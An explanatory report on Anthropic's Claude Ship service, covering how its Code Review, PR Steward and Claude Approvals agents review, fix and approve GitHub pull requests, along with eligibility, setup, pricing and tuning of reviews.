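# Claude Ship: how Anthropic's service reviews, fixes and approves pull requests

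## What Claude Ship is and what led to it

Claude Ship is a set of three AI agents that check, repair and approve proposed changes to software. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in several steps, reading files, running commands and posting comments. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, introduced Claude Ship on November 23, 2026 for teams that keep their code on GitHub, a website for storing code and discussing changes to it. Claude could already write code and comment on it, but with Claude Ship a team can also let Claude give the approval that most teams have reserved for a person.

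### One small change, from opening to merging

An invented online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more. A customer spends exactly $50 and still pays for delivery, because the program checks whether the total is greater than 50 instead of at least 50. The fix is to add one character, changing `>` to `>=`.

The shop keeps its code in a repository, a shared folder with a record of every past version. A developer makes the fix on a branch, a separate working copy, so customers see no difference yet. She then opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to add her change to the main version of the code. Accepting the proposal is called merging. Each PR has its own page on GitHub, with room for comments and a diff, which shows the old and new lines side by side.

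Opening the PR starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests every proposed change. One test fails. Somebody wrote it years ago to check that a $50 order is charged for delivery, so the test is out of date and the fix is fine. The developer corrects the test and pushes the new version (uploads it to GitHub), and CI runs again.

Meanwhile, a colleague has merged a different PR that raised the threshold on the same line from $50 to $60. GitHub now has two edits to that line and no way to choose between them, which is called a merge conflict. Park (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Ship Lets AI Review and Approve Code Changes*, compares it to two authors rewriting the same paragraph of a shared document at the same time. The developer resolves the conflict by hand, setting the condition to $60 or greater.

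A code reviewer, usually a colleague, then reads the diff and comments, asks for changes or approves. This reviewer asks whether the program compares the total before or after it subtracts a discount voucher. The developer finds that it compares the total before subtracting the voucher, and pushes another fix. According to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, an account from inside Anthropic, this kind of review is meant to catch faults before they reach users and to spread knowledge of the code around the team.

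Branch protection rules are the GitHub settings that oblige developers to wait for these steps. They list the checks and approvals a change needs before anyone can merge it. If a check on that list, called a required check, fails, GitHub blocks the merge until it passes. Developers can still merge when a check that isn't on the list fails. The check that Code Review adds to a PR always ends with a neutral result, according to the agent's documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, so it never blocks a merge by itself. The check from Claude Approvals can block a merge, but only if the team has marked it as required in GitHub, as the German site KIberblick notes in *Claude Ship* (2026).

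The last piece is a CODEOWNERS file, a plain text file in the repository that pairs folders and files with the people responsible for them. In the shop, one line assigns the checkout folder to the payments team, so GitHub automatically requests a review from that team. A branch protection rule can also require a code owner's approval before merging. *AI in the PR review loop*, a page from Anthropic's training courses, recommends such a rule for teams that don't want the same party to write and approve code. Requiring only a set number of approvals doesn't guarantee that a person approves the change, because GitHub can count a bot's approving review toward that number.

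The payments team approves the pull request, the required checks pass, and the developer merges it. If the fix turns out to be wrong, someone can revert it, which means undoing the merged change.

### What Anthropic announced

Writing that fix took a minute. The rest could easily take a day, most of it spent waiting and then returning to code the developer had stopped thinking about. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) lists much the same interruptions: CI fails, a review comes back with six comments, or an update to the main code creates a conflict. Each is tiny but pulls a developer away from other work. On the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, an agent now commonly does this follow-up.

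Claude Ship divides the follow-up among three agents. *Introducing Claude Ship* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the whole service as available in beta, but only two of the agents are.

| Agent | What it does | Status at launch | In the delivery example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Review | It looks for problems in a PR, double-checks what it finds and posts the results as comments. | Generally available | It might raise the voucher question before the colleague does. |
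| PR Steward | It pushes fixes for failing checks, merge conflicts and review comments. | Beta | It could correct the old test and settle the conflict. |
| Claude Approvals | It applies the team's approval policy and can approve a change where the policy allows. | Beta | It would hold the PR for the payments team, or approve it, depending on the policy. |

Anthropic designed PR Steward not to approve or merge anything. The third agent handles approval, following rules that the team writes in a file in the repository. Anthropic compares this arrangement to a smarter CODEOWNERS file. A CODEOWNERS file sorts changes only by their location in the code, whereas an approval policy can also use Code Review's findings and questions the team writes in plain language, such as how risky a change is. The comparison is only partly accurate, because a CODEOWNERS file just names people to ask, while an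 approval policy can also leave the decision to Claude. Some changes may therefore get no review from a colleague.

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Ship*, suggests that teams add the three agents one at a time, beginning with Code Review on a single repository. The service is available on the Team and Enterprise plans, and administrators decide where it runs. A developer can also start the process from Claude Code with `/ship`. According to KIberblick, Claude then pushes the branch, opens the PR and triggers the review.

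### From comments to approvals

Eight and a half months earlier, on March 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Code Review as a research preview, an early version for customers to try. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel, test each suspected bug to weed out false alarms and rank the rest by severity. Anthropic was already running the system on nearly every PR of its own, and the share receiving substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. Unlike Claude Ship, Code Review did not approve PRs, which was "still a human call". Its stated purpose was to let human reviewers keep up with the volume of changes.

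GitHub moved the line first. Its AI assistant, Copilot, had been reviewing PRs for some time: GitHub's *Copilot code review now generally available* (2025) dates from April 4, 2025, and more than a million developers had used the feature by then, after little more than a month of public preview. In that role Copilot commented on code while the developer waited for a human reviewer. On September 1, 2026 GitHub added the other half. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) sets out two changes that are easy to run together:

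- Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the PR is ready to approve. The assessment has no effect on whether the PR can merge.
- If administrators switch the feature on, Copilot can submit an actual approval, and GitHub counts it toward the number of approvals that the repository requires.

The second ability is off by default and came out as a public preview. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organization or a repository, and within a repository they can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. If someone pushes new code after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a person's, and the developer has to request a new review.

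Claude Ship was not the first product of its kind. GitHub had published its version nearly twelve weeks earlier, and KIberblick correctly described Anthropic as following it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Ship automates the final stage of the software development pipeline*, nevertheless called automatic approval under a team's own policies something "that has not been seen before". A narrower claim about those policies would have been easier to defend, because the limits in GitHub's announcement concern which files Copilot may approve, while a Claude policy can also consider what the change does and set how many people must agree to it.

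Code Review had left preview and become generally available by October 15, 2026, the date of the blog post *Anthropic's code review push looks useful* (claudenews, 2026). The post doesn't give the exact release date, and it is weak evidence for the details because it comments on a report by the technology site The Next Web. The blogger reports that the release came with $50,000 in promotional credits and that a review took six to ten minutes. The average in March was about 20 minutes. Companies that use GitHub's data residency option, which lets them choose the region where GitHub stores their code, could use Code Review but could not claim the credits. The blogger complained that this excluded many of the European customers who care most about where their code is stored.

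Also on October 15, Anthropic's developer blog published Wang's account of how the Claude Code team reviews its own work, in which a human no longer had to approve every change. Every change passes through CI, a review by Claude and a separate security review. A classifier model then estimates how risky the change is and determines whether it needs zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person. The team aims for most PRs to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author. Claude Approvals, released five and a half weeks later, offers customers a very similar process.

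### Why review fell behind

Anthropic says this happened because its developers came to produce code faster than anyone could read it. In November it wrote that most teams want a person to approve every change, which is easy to keep up with as long as people write every line. Anthropic says they mostly no longer do. According to Wang, Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) repeats that figure.

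In March, Anthropic reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Customers were telling the company every week that many PRs were skimmed rather than read carefully. The number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's monorepo, a single large repository that holds the code of many projects, then rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

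Even at five minutes per change, having a person review every change to the monorepo would have taken roughly 208 hours a day in May, or 26 people reading for eight hours each. By September, after a twelvefold rise in changes, it would have taken about 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 people. Wang concludes that manual, line-by-line review is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible at this speed.

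The 90% and 30,000 figures describe different code, because Claude Code has its own repository outside the monorepo. Wang reports heavy pressure in that repository but gives no daily count for it. The number of changes also doesn't measure how much was built, since agents may split the same work into smaller changes. All the figures come from Anthropic, which sells both the tool that writes the code and the one that reviews it.

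Few companies can be anywhere near 30,000 changes a day, but the complaint is common. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes the queue of PRs as the new constraint for development teams in general. On Anthropic's product page, Vatsal Bhatt, a director of engineering at the telecommunications company TELUS, says that reviewers there were already using Claude Code to cope with the volume before Claude Ship existed. Anthropic selected that testimonial, but even without a new product, a team with more changes to approve than it can read could well have started asking a model to read them.

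Having Claude Ship approve pull requests is one way to deal with a review bottleneck. A team could also write less code, hire reviewers, or keep a person on every change and accept the wait. Wang defends the team's choice by arguing that "did a human read the code?" was always an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check, human or automated, is the right one to catch it. The same post counts the hours people spend repairing what bad code breaks as human time, so the team tracks how often it reverts changes and how often incidents occur. If those rates rise, the time people saved on reading has only moved to repairs.

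## Who can use Claude Ship and what it costs

Whether a team can try Claude Ship depends on its Claude plan, where it keeps its code and the privacy settings of its Claude account. Anthropic charges by the amount of text its agents process, with no fixed price per review.

### Checking whether a team qualifies

Anthropic offers Claude Ship only on its Team and Enterprise plans. Developers on other plans can type `/code-review` in Claude Code to have Claude check a set of changes and, if asked, post its findings on the pull request. This command doesn't need the GitHub app that Claude Ship requires, but it doesn't start automatically when someone opens a pull request.

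The team's code also has to be on GitHub. All three agents work on github.com, including GitHub Enterprise Cloud, the edition that GitHub hosts for large companies. The sources disagree about GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines. KIberblick names only PR Steward as working on it, but the index of Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs* lists code review among the features that a company can connect to its own server. For Claude Approvals, Anthropic names only github.com. KIberblick found no mention of GitLab, a competing site, though a GitLab team can run Claude in its own CI through a separate integration.

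Privacy settings rule out some teams that pass both of these checks. In Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for that agent, the company excludes organizations that use any of the following:

- Zero Data Retention, under which Anthropic doesn't keep a customer's prompts and Claude's answers after processing them
- the HIPAA configuration, for organizations that handle patient data under US health privacy law
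- customer-managed encryption keys, which let the customer control the keys that unlock its stored data

According to KIberblick, the same exclusions apply to Claude Ship as a whole. Anthropic had already applied the first two to Code Review during the research preview. It also left Code Review out of its business associate agreement, the contract US law requires before a vendor can handle patient data for a hospital or an insurer.

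Two more settings prevent an organization from starting Claude Approvals. One is for FERPA, the US law on student records. The other is Access Transparency, which at other cloud providers means a log of when their staff look at a customer's data. Anthropic lists these limits in its documentation for Approvals, so a university might still be able to use the other two agents, but it should ask Anthropic first.

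| Requirement or setting | Code Review | PR Steward | Claude Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or Enterprise plan | Required | Required | Required |
| github.com or GitHub Enterprise Cloud | Works | Works | Works |
| GitHub Enterprise Server | Sources disagree | Works if connected | Not listed |
| Zero Data Retention, HIPAA configuration or customer-managed keys | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
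| FERPA or Access Transparency settings | Unclear | Unclear | Can't start |

KIberblick points out that the exclusions affect teams that use Claude only under strict privacy settings. It advises teams considering the service to find out first what data Anthropic would store.

### Connecting Claude to GitHub

Claude accesses a team's code through a GitHub App, a program that an organization installs on GitHub and gives access to chosen repositories. Whoever sets it up must be an Owner of the team's Claude organization and have permission to install apps in its GitHub organization. In a large company, the Owner and the person who can install apps may be different people.

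As Anthropic described the setup during the research preview, the Owner starts from Claude's admin settings, picks the GitHub organization, chooses which repositories the app may open and accepts the app's permissions. Back in Claude's settings, the Owner selects the repositories that Code Review should cover and decides when reviews run. Someone then opens a trial PR. If reviews are automatic, a check named "Claude Code Review" should appear within a few minutes. If it doesn't, the Owner should confirm that the repository is on the list and that the app has access to it.

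Code Review needs read access to the repository's contents, and write access to pull requests and checks so that it can post comments and results. PR Steward also needs write access to the repository's contents so that it can push fixes. The app requests more permissions than Code Review needs because other Claude features share the same set. A cautious team can limit the app to a single repository at first.

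According to KIberblick, an Owner also has to switch Claude Ship on. Once the prerequisites are in place, anyone who can merge a policy file into the main version of the code can turn on Claude Approvals without a further decision from an administrator. An Owner can turn it off for the whole organization. Approvals costs money even in observe mode, when it only reports what it would decide, so a developer with merge rights can start a new expense without asking anyone responsible for the budget.

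### What starts a paid run

Anthropic charges by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The agents use tokens as they read code and write answers, so reviewing a large change in a complicated codebase costs more than reviewing a corrected typo.

KIberblick reports that the charges go to the organization's usage credits, which are separate from the usage included in its plan. Anthropic bills those credits at its standard API rates, the prices programmers pay to call Claude from their own software. Purchased credits expire after 12 months, and Anthropic doesn't refund them. If a company gets Claude Code through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic still bills it for Code Review.

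During the research preview, which began in March 2026, Anthropic estimated that a review cost $15 to $25 on average. That estimate is now a poor basis for a budget, because reviews had reportedly become much faster by October and teams can now choose between Quick, Standard and Deep reviews. The price may not have fallen, however.

| Agent | What starts a paid run | How to have fewer runs |
|---|---|---|
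| Code Review | Opening a PR, pushing to it or asking for a review, depending on the repository's setting | Review each PR once, or only on request |
| PR Steward | An open PR or, in Manual mode, the comment `@claude steward` | Use Manual mode, or comment `@claude stop` |
| Claude Approvals | A PR that it evaluates against the team's policy, even in observe mode | Limit the number of repositories with a policy file |

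The Code Review setting probably affects the bill most. A team that chooses a review after every push pays for each one. Under the other settings, a developer can still request a single review by commenting `@claude review`. Commenting `@claude review always` also triggers a review after every later push, with a charge each time. Before an update in July 2026, `@claude review` did this too, so older instructions may be misleading. Adding an approval policy can also change which reviews start automatically.

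People without write access to a repository can't easily increase the bill. They usually propose changes from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository. Code Review doesn't review PRs from forks until someone with write access asks it to, and PR Steward doesn't start on PRs from forks, draft PRs or PRs that bots open.

### Capping the bill

An administrator can set a monthly spending limit for Code Review in Claude's usage settings. Anthropic advises teams to set one when they connect their first repository, and to check the average cost per review before connecting more. PR Steward has no limit until someone creates one, according to KIberblick. The missing limit is easy to overlook because PR Steward can start on its own, and each fix it pushes may trigger another paid review.

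When spending reaches the Code Review limit, the agent skips the review and posts a comment on the PR explaining why. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, reviews resume at the start of the next billing period or as soon as an administrator raises the limit. Developers can still merge PRs while reviews are paused, so a team that runs out of budget on the 20th could merge ten days of changes without these reviews.

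According to KIberblick, which cites Anthropic's documentation, an agent that is already on keeps running and adding to the bill even if the administrator switches off usage credits. To stop the charges, the administrator has to switch off Claude Ship itself.

Anthropic also lets Owners set one spending limit for the whole organization. However, people who go over a spending limit can lose access to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, another Anthropic product, until the next billing period or a change to the limit, according to Anthropic. Separate limits for the agents are less likely to leave developers without their coding tools.

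Administrators can open an analytics page that shows how many PRs Code Review has covered and how much it has cost. The settings page shows the average cost per review for each repository. Anthropic estimates the analytics figures for individual repositories at list price, before discounts and credits, and counts only the reviews that Claude posted. It refers customers to their bill for exact spending.

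### A monthly budget for 200 pull requests

A rough budget for Code Review needs only one multiplication:

monthly cost = pull requests × reviews per pull request × average price per review

The table below assumes a team that opens 200 pull requests a month. Every price in it is also an assumption. The $20 figure is the middle of the old preview estimate, and the two lower figures are guesses at what a cheaper review might cost. The last column shows what the smallest launch credit, $10,000, would cover.

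| Assumed price per review | One review per PR (200 reviews) | Three reviews per PR (600 reviews) | Reviews covered by $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1,000 | $3,000 | 2,000 |
| $10 | $2,000 | $6,000 | 1,000 |
| $20 | $4,000 | $12,000 | 500 |

If the team sets Code Review to run only when someone opens a pull request, it pays for one review per PR. If it chooses a review after every push, it pays for three reviews of a PR that later receives two pushes with fixes. With that setting, even the one-character free-delivery fix described earlier would have meant paying for four reviews: one when the developer opened the PR, and one each after she corrected the old test, resolved the merge conflict and dealt with the voucher. Each review of such a small change would probably cost less than the average.

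A spending limit has to match the review setting. Suppose the team assumes each review costs $10, plans for one review per PR and sets a monthly limit of $2,000. If someone then switches the repository to a review after every push, and each PR gets three reviews, the team will reach its limit in about ten days.

The table leaves out PR Steward and Claude Approvals, which are also billed by the token. Their cost depends on how often checks fail, how many comments need fixes and what Claude has to judge under the policy. A team can measure this cost by running each agent on one repository for a few weeks and checking the bill.

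For comparison, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* puts average spending on Claude Code at $150 to $250 per developer per month across its enterprise customers. If ten developers open the 200 PRs (another assumption), they would spend $1,500 to $2,500 a month on Claude Code. At $10 a review, checking each PR once would add $2,000, about the same amount. Checking each one three times would add $6,000, more than twice what the team would spend on Claude Code.

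Whether that is expensive depends on what the reviews save. If an hour of a developer's time costs the company $100, which is also an assumption, a $10 review has to save six minutes to pay for itself. Three reviews have to save 18 minutes in total, and the second and third may find little if the fixes were small.

### Using the launch credit

Eligible Enterprise organizations can claim at least $10,000 in Claude Ship credits. KIberblick puts the amount at $10,000 to $50,000, depending on how many Claude Code licenses the organization has. Organizations must claim the credits by January 15, 2027 and use them within 30 days of claiming. Team plans aren't eligible. Enterprise customers that use GitHub's data residency option were reportedly excluded from the October credits for that reason, so they may want to check the current terms before counting on the money.

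The team in the example would struggle to spend the $10,000 credit within 30 days. At an assumed $10 a review, the credit covers 1,000 reviews, or five months' worth at one review per PR. The team would use $2,000 in 30 days and lose the other $8,000. With three reviews per PR, it would use $6,000 and lose $4,000. It would spend the whole credit only if each review cost $20 and each PR had three reviews. The credit would then run out on about day 25, and the team would pay $2,000 for the last 100 reviews. Anthropic describes the money as credits for Claude Ship, so the other two agents should be able to use some of what Code Review leaves over.

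An organization therefore gets more from the credit if it installs the app, chooses its repositories and sets its spending limits before claiming it. If it waits until January 15 to claim, it has until February 14 to spend the credit.

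## Having Claude review a pull request

Code Review looks for bugs that would break a program in use. Anthropic says it doesn't comment on formatting or missing tests by default, though a team can ask it to. An invented bug in the online shop from the earlier example shows how it works.

### From a changed line to a posted finding

The shop has a function, `cart_total`, that returns the price of an order in dollars. A developer changes it to return cents, because whole numbers avoid rounding errors:

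```diff
- return total
+ return round(total * 100)
```

She also updates the receipt page, which now divides the number by 100 before showing it. But she forgets `delivery.py`, which gives free delivery if `cart_total(order) >= 60`. That used to mean $60 and now means 60 cents, so nearly every customer gets free delivery. The tests still pass, because the delivery test replaces `cart_total` with a stand-in that always returns 60. A colleague who reads only the diff would miss the bug, because `delivery.py` isn't in it.

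If the repository has automatic reviews, opening a pull request starts one. Claude doesn't review a draft PR until the developer marks it ready or someone requests a review. The request, `@claude review`, has to come at the start of an ordinary comment on the PR, not in a comment on a line of code. Qodex's *Claude Code Review* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software testing, warns that Claude may not recognize the person asking, and so not respond, because GitHub hides organization membership by default. Making the membership public or adding the person to the repository as a collaborator fixes this.

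Several agents then read the change at the same time on Anthropic's servers. Each looks for a different kind of problem, such as faulty logic or a security hole, and reads the surrounding code as well as the diff. When Code Review launched in March, Anthropic said large or complex changes get more agents and trivial ones get a lighter pass. In the shop, one agent looks up where else the program uses `cart_total` and finds the comparison in `delivery.py`. Another flags that the confirmation email may now show $4,500 for a $45 order.

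Before the developer sees either suspicion, other agents check it against what the code does and try to prove it wrong. Wang says that on the Claude Code team, these agents vote on each finding. In this case, the agents find that the email uses the same conversion as the receipt page, so they drop that suspicion. They keep the delivery bug because nothing converts the cents back to dollars before the comparison.

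Anthropic also has an open-source review plugin. According to Qodex, it scores its confidence in each issue from 0 to 100 and drops any issue under 80. The managed service may filter differently. Qodex also repeats a claim by CodeAnt, a competitor, that the managed reviewer can't run the code it reads. If so, it could miss bugs that appear only with real data or particular timing.

Code Review then removes duplicates and ranks the remaining findings by severity.

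| Severity | Meaning | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Important | A bug to fix before merging | Orders over 60 cents get free delivery. |
| Nit | A minor problem that needn't delay the merge | A note above `cart_total` still describes the result as dollars. |
| Pre-existing | A bug that was there before this PR | The program accepts expired vouchers. |

The delivery bug might appear as this comment on the line the developer changed:

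> **Important:** `cart_total` now returns cents, but `delivery.py` still compares it with 60, so any order of 60 cents or more gets free delivery. Comparing it with 6000 would fix this.

Anthropic promises findings that state the problem, what triggers it and the fix in a few sentences. The developer can expand "Why this was flagged" to read how Claude checked the problem. The Claude Code Review check on the PR also lists every finding, including any that GitHub can't place as a comment because the developer has since pushed code that moved the line.

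Code Review doesn't respond to her replies. If she agrees with a comment, she fixes the code and pushes. If the repository runs a review after every push, the next review closes the comment thread. If she disagrees, she closes the thread herself. She can also rate each comment with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anthropic collects these ratings after the PR merges and uses them to tune the reviewer, but they don't affect the PR.

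The check never blocks a merge, even when it reports an Important finding. A team that wants Important findings to block merges can have its own CI read the number of findings at each severity from the check's output and fail if any are Important. On the Claude Code team, open findings do block the merge.

### Choosing between Quick, Standard and Deep

Anthropic named three review levels when it introduced Claude Ship in November but did not define them. According to Qodex, which cites Anthropic's documentation as of November 11, Quick is the lightest and cheapest, Standard is the default, and Deep is the most thorough and expensive. An Owner sets the level for the whole organization and can override it for any repository.

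The choice depends mainly on how much harm a missed bug could do. Quick makes sense for prototypes, internal tools and documentation, where someone can easily correct a mistake later. It also suits a busy repository that is reviewed after every push, because the team pays for each review. Deep is easier to justify for code that handles payments, logins or permanent changes to stored data. For most other code, Standard is a reasonable start, since the team can see what it catches before paying for Deep.

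A level applies to a whole repository, so if the shop keeps its checkout and help pages in the same one, it can't give them different levels. It could choose Deep for the checkout and tell Claude to report only severe problems in the help pages. It could also stay on Standard and have developers use a command, described below, to request a more thorough cloud review of individual risky changes.

### Giving Claude the team's own rules

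Code Review reads two kinds of instruction file from the repository. `CLAUDE.md` holds general project instructions, which Claude Code also follows when it writes code. A team can put one in any folder, and its rules apply only to files in that folder and its subfolders. If a PR newly breaks one of these rules, Code Review reports a Nit. It also reports when a change makes the file out of date. For example, if the shop's `CLAUDE.md` describes all prices as dollars, Code Review should comment on that description when a PR switches prices to cents.

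`REVIEW.md` holds instructions for reviews only, and there is one per repository, in its top folder. The agents that find and check problems receive its full text, and the agents that rank and report them consult it. Anthropic says rules work more reliably here than in a long `CLAUDE.md`. The shop might add this one:

```markdown
Treat any change to the unit or currency of a price as Important
until you have checked every place that uses the price. Cite the
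file and line for each problem.
```

The first sentence should get the agents to read files like `delivery.py` even when the diff looks harmless. The second should reduce false alarms, because it tells agents not to report a problem they have only guessed from a function's name. Neither effect is certain, because a language model may not follow its instructions every time.

Teams can also use the file to redefine severity. In a sample for a backend service, Anthropic reserves Important for findings that would break behavior, leak data or prevent a rollback. Style and naming issues are Nits at most. Under these rules, Claude reports no more than five Nits per review and skips generated files and anything CI already checks.

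Claude can also compare a change with the team's written plans. In a training example from Anthropic, a page in an insurer's customer portal fetches data from an older system every time the page redraws. The plan in the repository requires the page to keep a copy of the data, because the older system can handle only 50 requests a second, so Claude reports an Important finding. A reviewer who didn't have the plan open would probably miss the problem, because nothing in the diff looks wrong.

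It's tempting to keep adding rules, but Anthropic warns that a long `REVIEW.md` weakens the ones that matter most. General background belongs in `CLAUDE.md`.

### Shortening wordy reviews

Some developers have found Claude's reviews tiresome to read. In *Calming Down Claude's Code Reviews* (mergesort, 2026), the developer Joe Fabisevich complains of getting a wall of text with every update to a PR. He includes a parody in which he changes a single piece of text and gets back praise, a checklist, a security observation and a question about whether he has considered a different piece of text.

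His remedy is a `REVIEW.md` that begins "Be terse. Spend effort investigating, not narrating." It limits each finding to two sentences and 60 words, unless the evidence needs more. It bans introductions, praise and summaries of the change, and allows Claude to report that it found nothing. The typical review is now one line saying Claude found nothing, sometimes with a suggestion for later.

The file limits the length of each finding but not the number of findings, and it tells Claude never to leave out a real issue to save space. That is safer than asking for a short review, which could lead Claude to omit a bug. But this is one team's experience, with no count of bugs found before and after. The file's mention of "the Action" suggests that the team ran Claude through GitHub Actions in its own CI rather than through the managed Code Review service. The same instructions should also work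 in the managed service, though its comments may be shorter to begin with.

### Reviewing code before opening a pull request

A developer can avoid many of these comments by running `/code-review` in Claude Code before she pushes. The command checks her unpushed commits (saved changes) and any uncommitted edits. It runs in the background, separately from the conversation in which Claude may have written the code. Osmani recommends starting with this command and running it a few times to learn what it catches and where it goes wrong.

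| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `/code-review` | Reviews the developer's current work and shows the findings only to her |
| `/code-review high 1234` | Reviews pull request 1234 at high effort |
| `/code-review --fix` | Reviews the work and edits the files to fix what it finds |
| `/code-review --comment 1234` | Posts the findings on pull request 1234 |
| `/code-review ultra` | Runs a more thorough review in the cloud |

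The effort level runs from low to max. At low, Claude reports only the findings it is most confident in, and at higher levels it adds some it is less sure of. Anthropic's October documentation counts medium among the broader settings, while Qodex groups it with low. Claude Code reuses the last level a developer typed, even in a new session, so if they used low to check a typo, a later review of a payment change will also run at low unless they set the level again.

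The developer should commit her work before using `--fix`. Claude Code's undo command, `/rewind`, doesn't reverse edits that a background review makes, so she may need Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on, to get her old files back.

The ultra option sends the work to a larger group of agents in Anthropic's cloud. Anthropic says that the agents independently reproduce every finding before reporting it, and that a review usually takes 5 to 15 minutes. By default, Claude Code rejects a branch with more than 500 changed files or 8,000 changed lines. Ultra is separate from the Deep level of Code Review. A developer starts an ultra review herself for one change, and it can cost extra. If she asks for the results on the PR, they appear under her GitHub account as a single comment, which doesn't count as a review or an approval.

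Until recently, the local command read `CLAUDE.md` but not `REVIEW.md`, so a developer could get Nits on her own machine that the team had told Code Review to leave out. Osmani's guide of November 24 warns readers about this. Since Claude Code 2.1.333, released on November 30, the command has read the `REVIEW.md` in the repository's default branch, usually the main version of the code, according to *Claude Code 2.1.333* (2026) on Start Debugging, a site that uses an AI agent to research and write its articles. A developer's edits to the file on her own branch therefore have no effect until they are merged, and older versions of Claude Code still ignore the file.

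### Telling whether the reviewer is too noisy or too quiet

It is easy to tell when Claude posts too many comments, because developers start closing them without changing any code. They may then close an Important one along with the rest. It is harder to tell when Claude posts too few, because a PR without comments looks the same whether the code is sound or Claude missed something.

| What the team notices | What to try |
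|---|---|
| Most comments are Nits | Cap the Nits, and skip anything CI already checks |
| Many findings turn out to be wrong | Require a file and line as evidence |
| Every push brings new minor complaints | Ask for only Important findings after the first review |
| Colleagues or users find bugs that Claude missed | Add a specific check, look for skip rules that are too broad, or try a higher level |
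| A large PR gets no comments | Open the check to see whether the review failed or ran out of time |

Anthropic itself has had trouble with noisy reviews. InfoQ reports that one of Anthropic's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

For a rough comparison, a team can use the figures Anthropic published in March from its own use. Code Review found issues in 84% of PRs with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of PRs under 50 lines, averaging 0.5. If a team's reviewer comments on nearly every tiny change, or rarely comments on very large ones, its results differ from Anthropic's. That isn't necessarily a problem, since teams differ in how much they test before opening a PR. Anthropic also said that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect,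 but that figure doesn't include any bad findings they ignored without marking.

Anthropic's analytics page shows how many comments Code Review closed because a developer fixed the problem. Comparing that number with the total posted gives a fair idea of how many comments were useful, at least in repositories where Claude reviews every push. Where Claude reviews each PR only once, the count is probably too low because no later review closes the threads.

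To find out what Claude misses, a team needs another way of finding bugs. It can keep a list of the bugs that reach users and check whether Claude reviewed the changes that caused them. It can also have a second model review changes Claude has already passed. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), 29 of 51 such reviews found a serious bug. The quickest test is to open a pull request with a deliberate mistake, such as the switch from dollars to cents, and see whether Claude finds it. One planted bug doesn't prove much, but a dozen modeled on the team's past mistakes would show where Claude is weak.

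## Having Claude fix a pull request

Code Review leaves fixes to the developer. PR Steward, the second agent in Claude Ship, can make them for her, along with fixes unrelated to the review. If no administrator has turned on PR Steward, she can get similar help with her own pull requests from two Claude Code commands, `/ship` and `/steward`.

### What PR Steward responds to

PR Steward responds to failing checks, merge conflicts and review comments, whether the comments come from Code Review, another review tool or a colleague. Anthropic says the agent also keeps the PR up to date as other people merge their work.

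Updating matters because two changes can break each other without touching the same line. Suppose a colleague merges a gift-wrapping page that reads `cart_total` as dollars, while the developer's PR switches it to cents. GitHub reports no conflict, and CI can find the problem only by testing the two changes together.

By default the agent runs in Anthropic's cloud, so it can work while the developer is away. It pushes each fix to the PR's branch and then, as Anthropic describes it, posts a comment with what it changed and how to undo it. In the shop, such a comment might read:

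> Changed the free-delivery threshold in `delivery.py` from 60 to 6000, because `cart_total` now returns cents. To undo this, run `git revert 4e1c9ab`.

The code at the end identifies the commit that contains the fix. Running `git revert` on that commit adds a new commit that undoes the fix, and both stay in the history. A developer who wants to undo a fix should probably stop PR Steward first, because reverting brings back the original problem and the agent may try to fix it again.

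Teams could already build something like this themselves. Anthropic's training course describes a setup in which someone tags `@claude` on a review comment and Claude pushes a fix through the team's own CI. Some teams also wrote a command that worked through every open comment and failing check until the PR needed only a code owner's approval.

So far the public evidence on PR Steward comes from customers that Anthropic quotes on its product page. Alex Devkar, a senior vice president at the used-car dealer Carvana, says that teams in its pilot spend less time on review feedback and can adjust how the agent suggests changes. Bhatt of TELUS says the agent helped contributors fix problems that Code Review had caught. Neither says how many fixes the agent made or how many of them developers had to undo.

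### Steering and stopping PR Steward

Developers control the agent with comments on the pull request.

| Comment | Effect |
|---|---|
| `@claude steward` | Starts PR Steward on this PR, if the team uses Manual mode |
| `@claude` and an instruction | Tells PR Steward what to do, such as "fix the test but leave the voucher code alone" |
| `@claude stop` | Makes PR Steward step back |

Anthropic recommends beginning in Manual mode and letting PR Steward start by itself once the team trusts it. Manual mode also avoids the small nuisance of Git rejecting a developer's push because the agent pushed a fix to the same branch while she was editing it on her computer. She would then have to combine the agent's work with hers before pushing again.

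PR Steward can push code to a pull request, but Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge one. Anthropic tells teams to use branch protection to require the approvals they want. This is sensible, because if the rules require only passing checks, a developer can merge as soon as PR Steward has fixed the last failing check. A colleague who approved the PR earlier won't have seen that fix.

### What `/ship` does, in order

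`/ship` comes with the latest version of Claude Code and works before an administrator has turned on any of the agents. When a branch has no PR yet, the command goes through these steps, according to Osmani:

1. **Commit.** Claude saves the developer's pending changes to the branch, creating one if necessary, and writes the commit message. It notifies her first, and she can cancel by pressing Esc.
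2. **Push and open the PR.** Claude does both under the developer's name.
3. **Review and fix.** Claude runs `/code-review`, unless Code Review has already covered that commit, and fixes the findings it judges valid.
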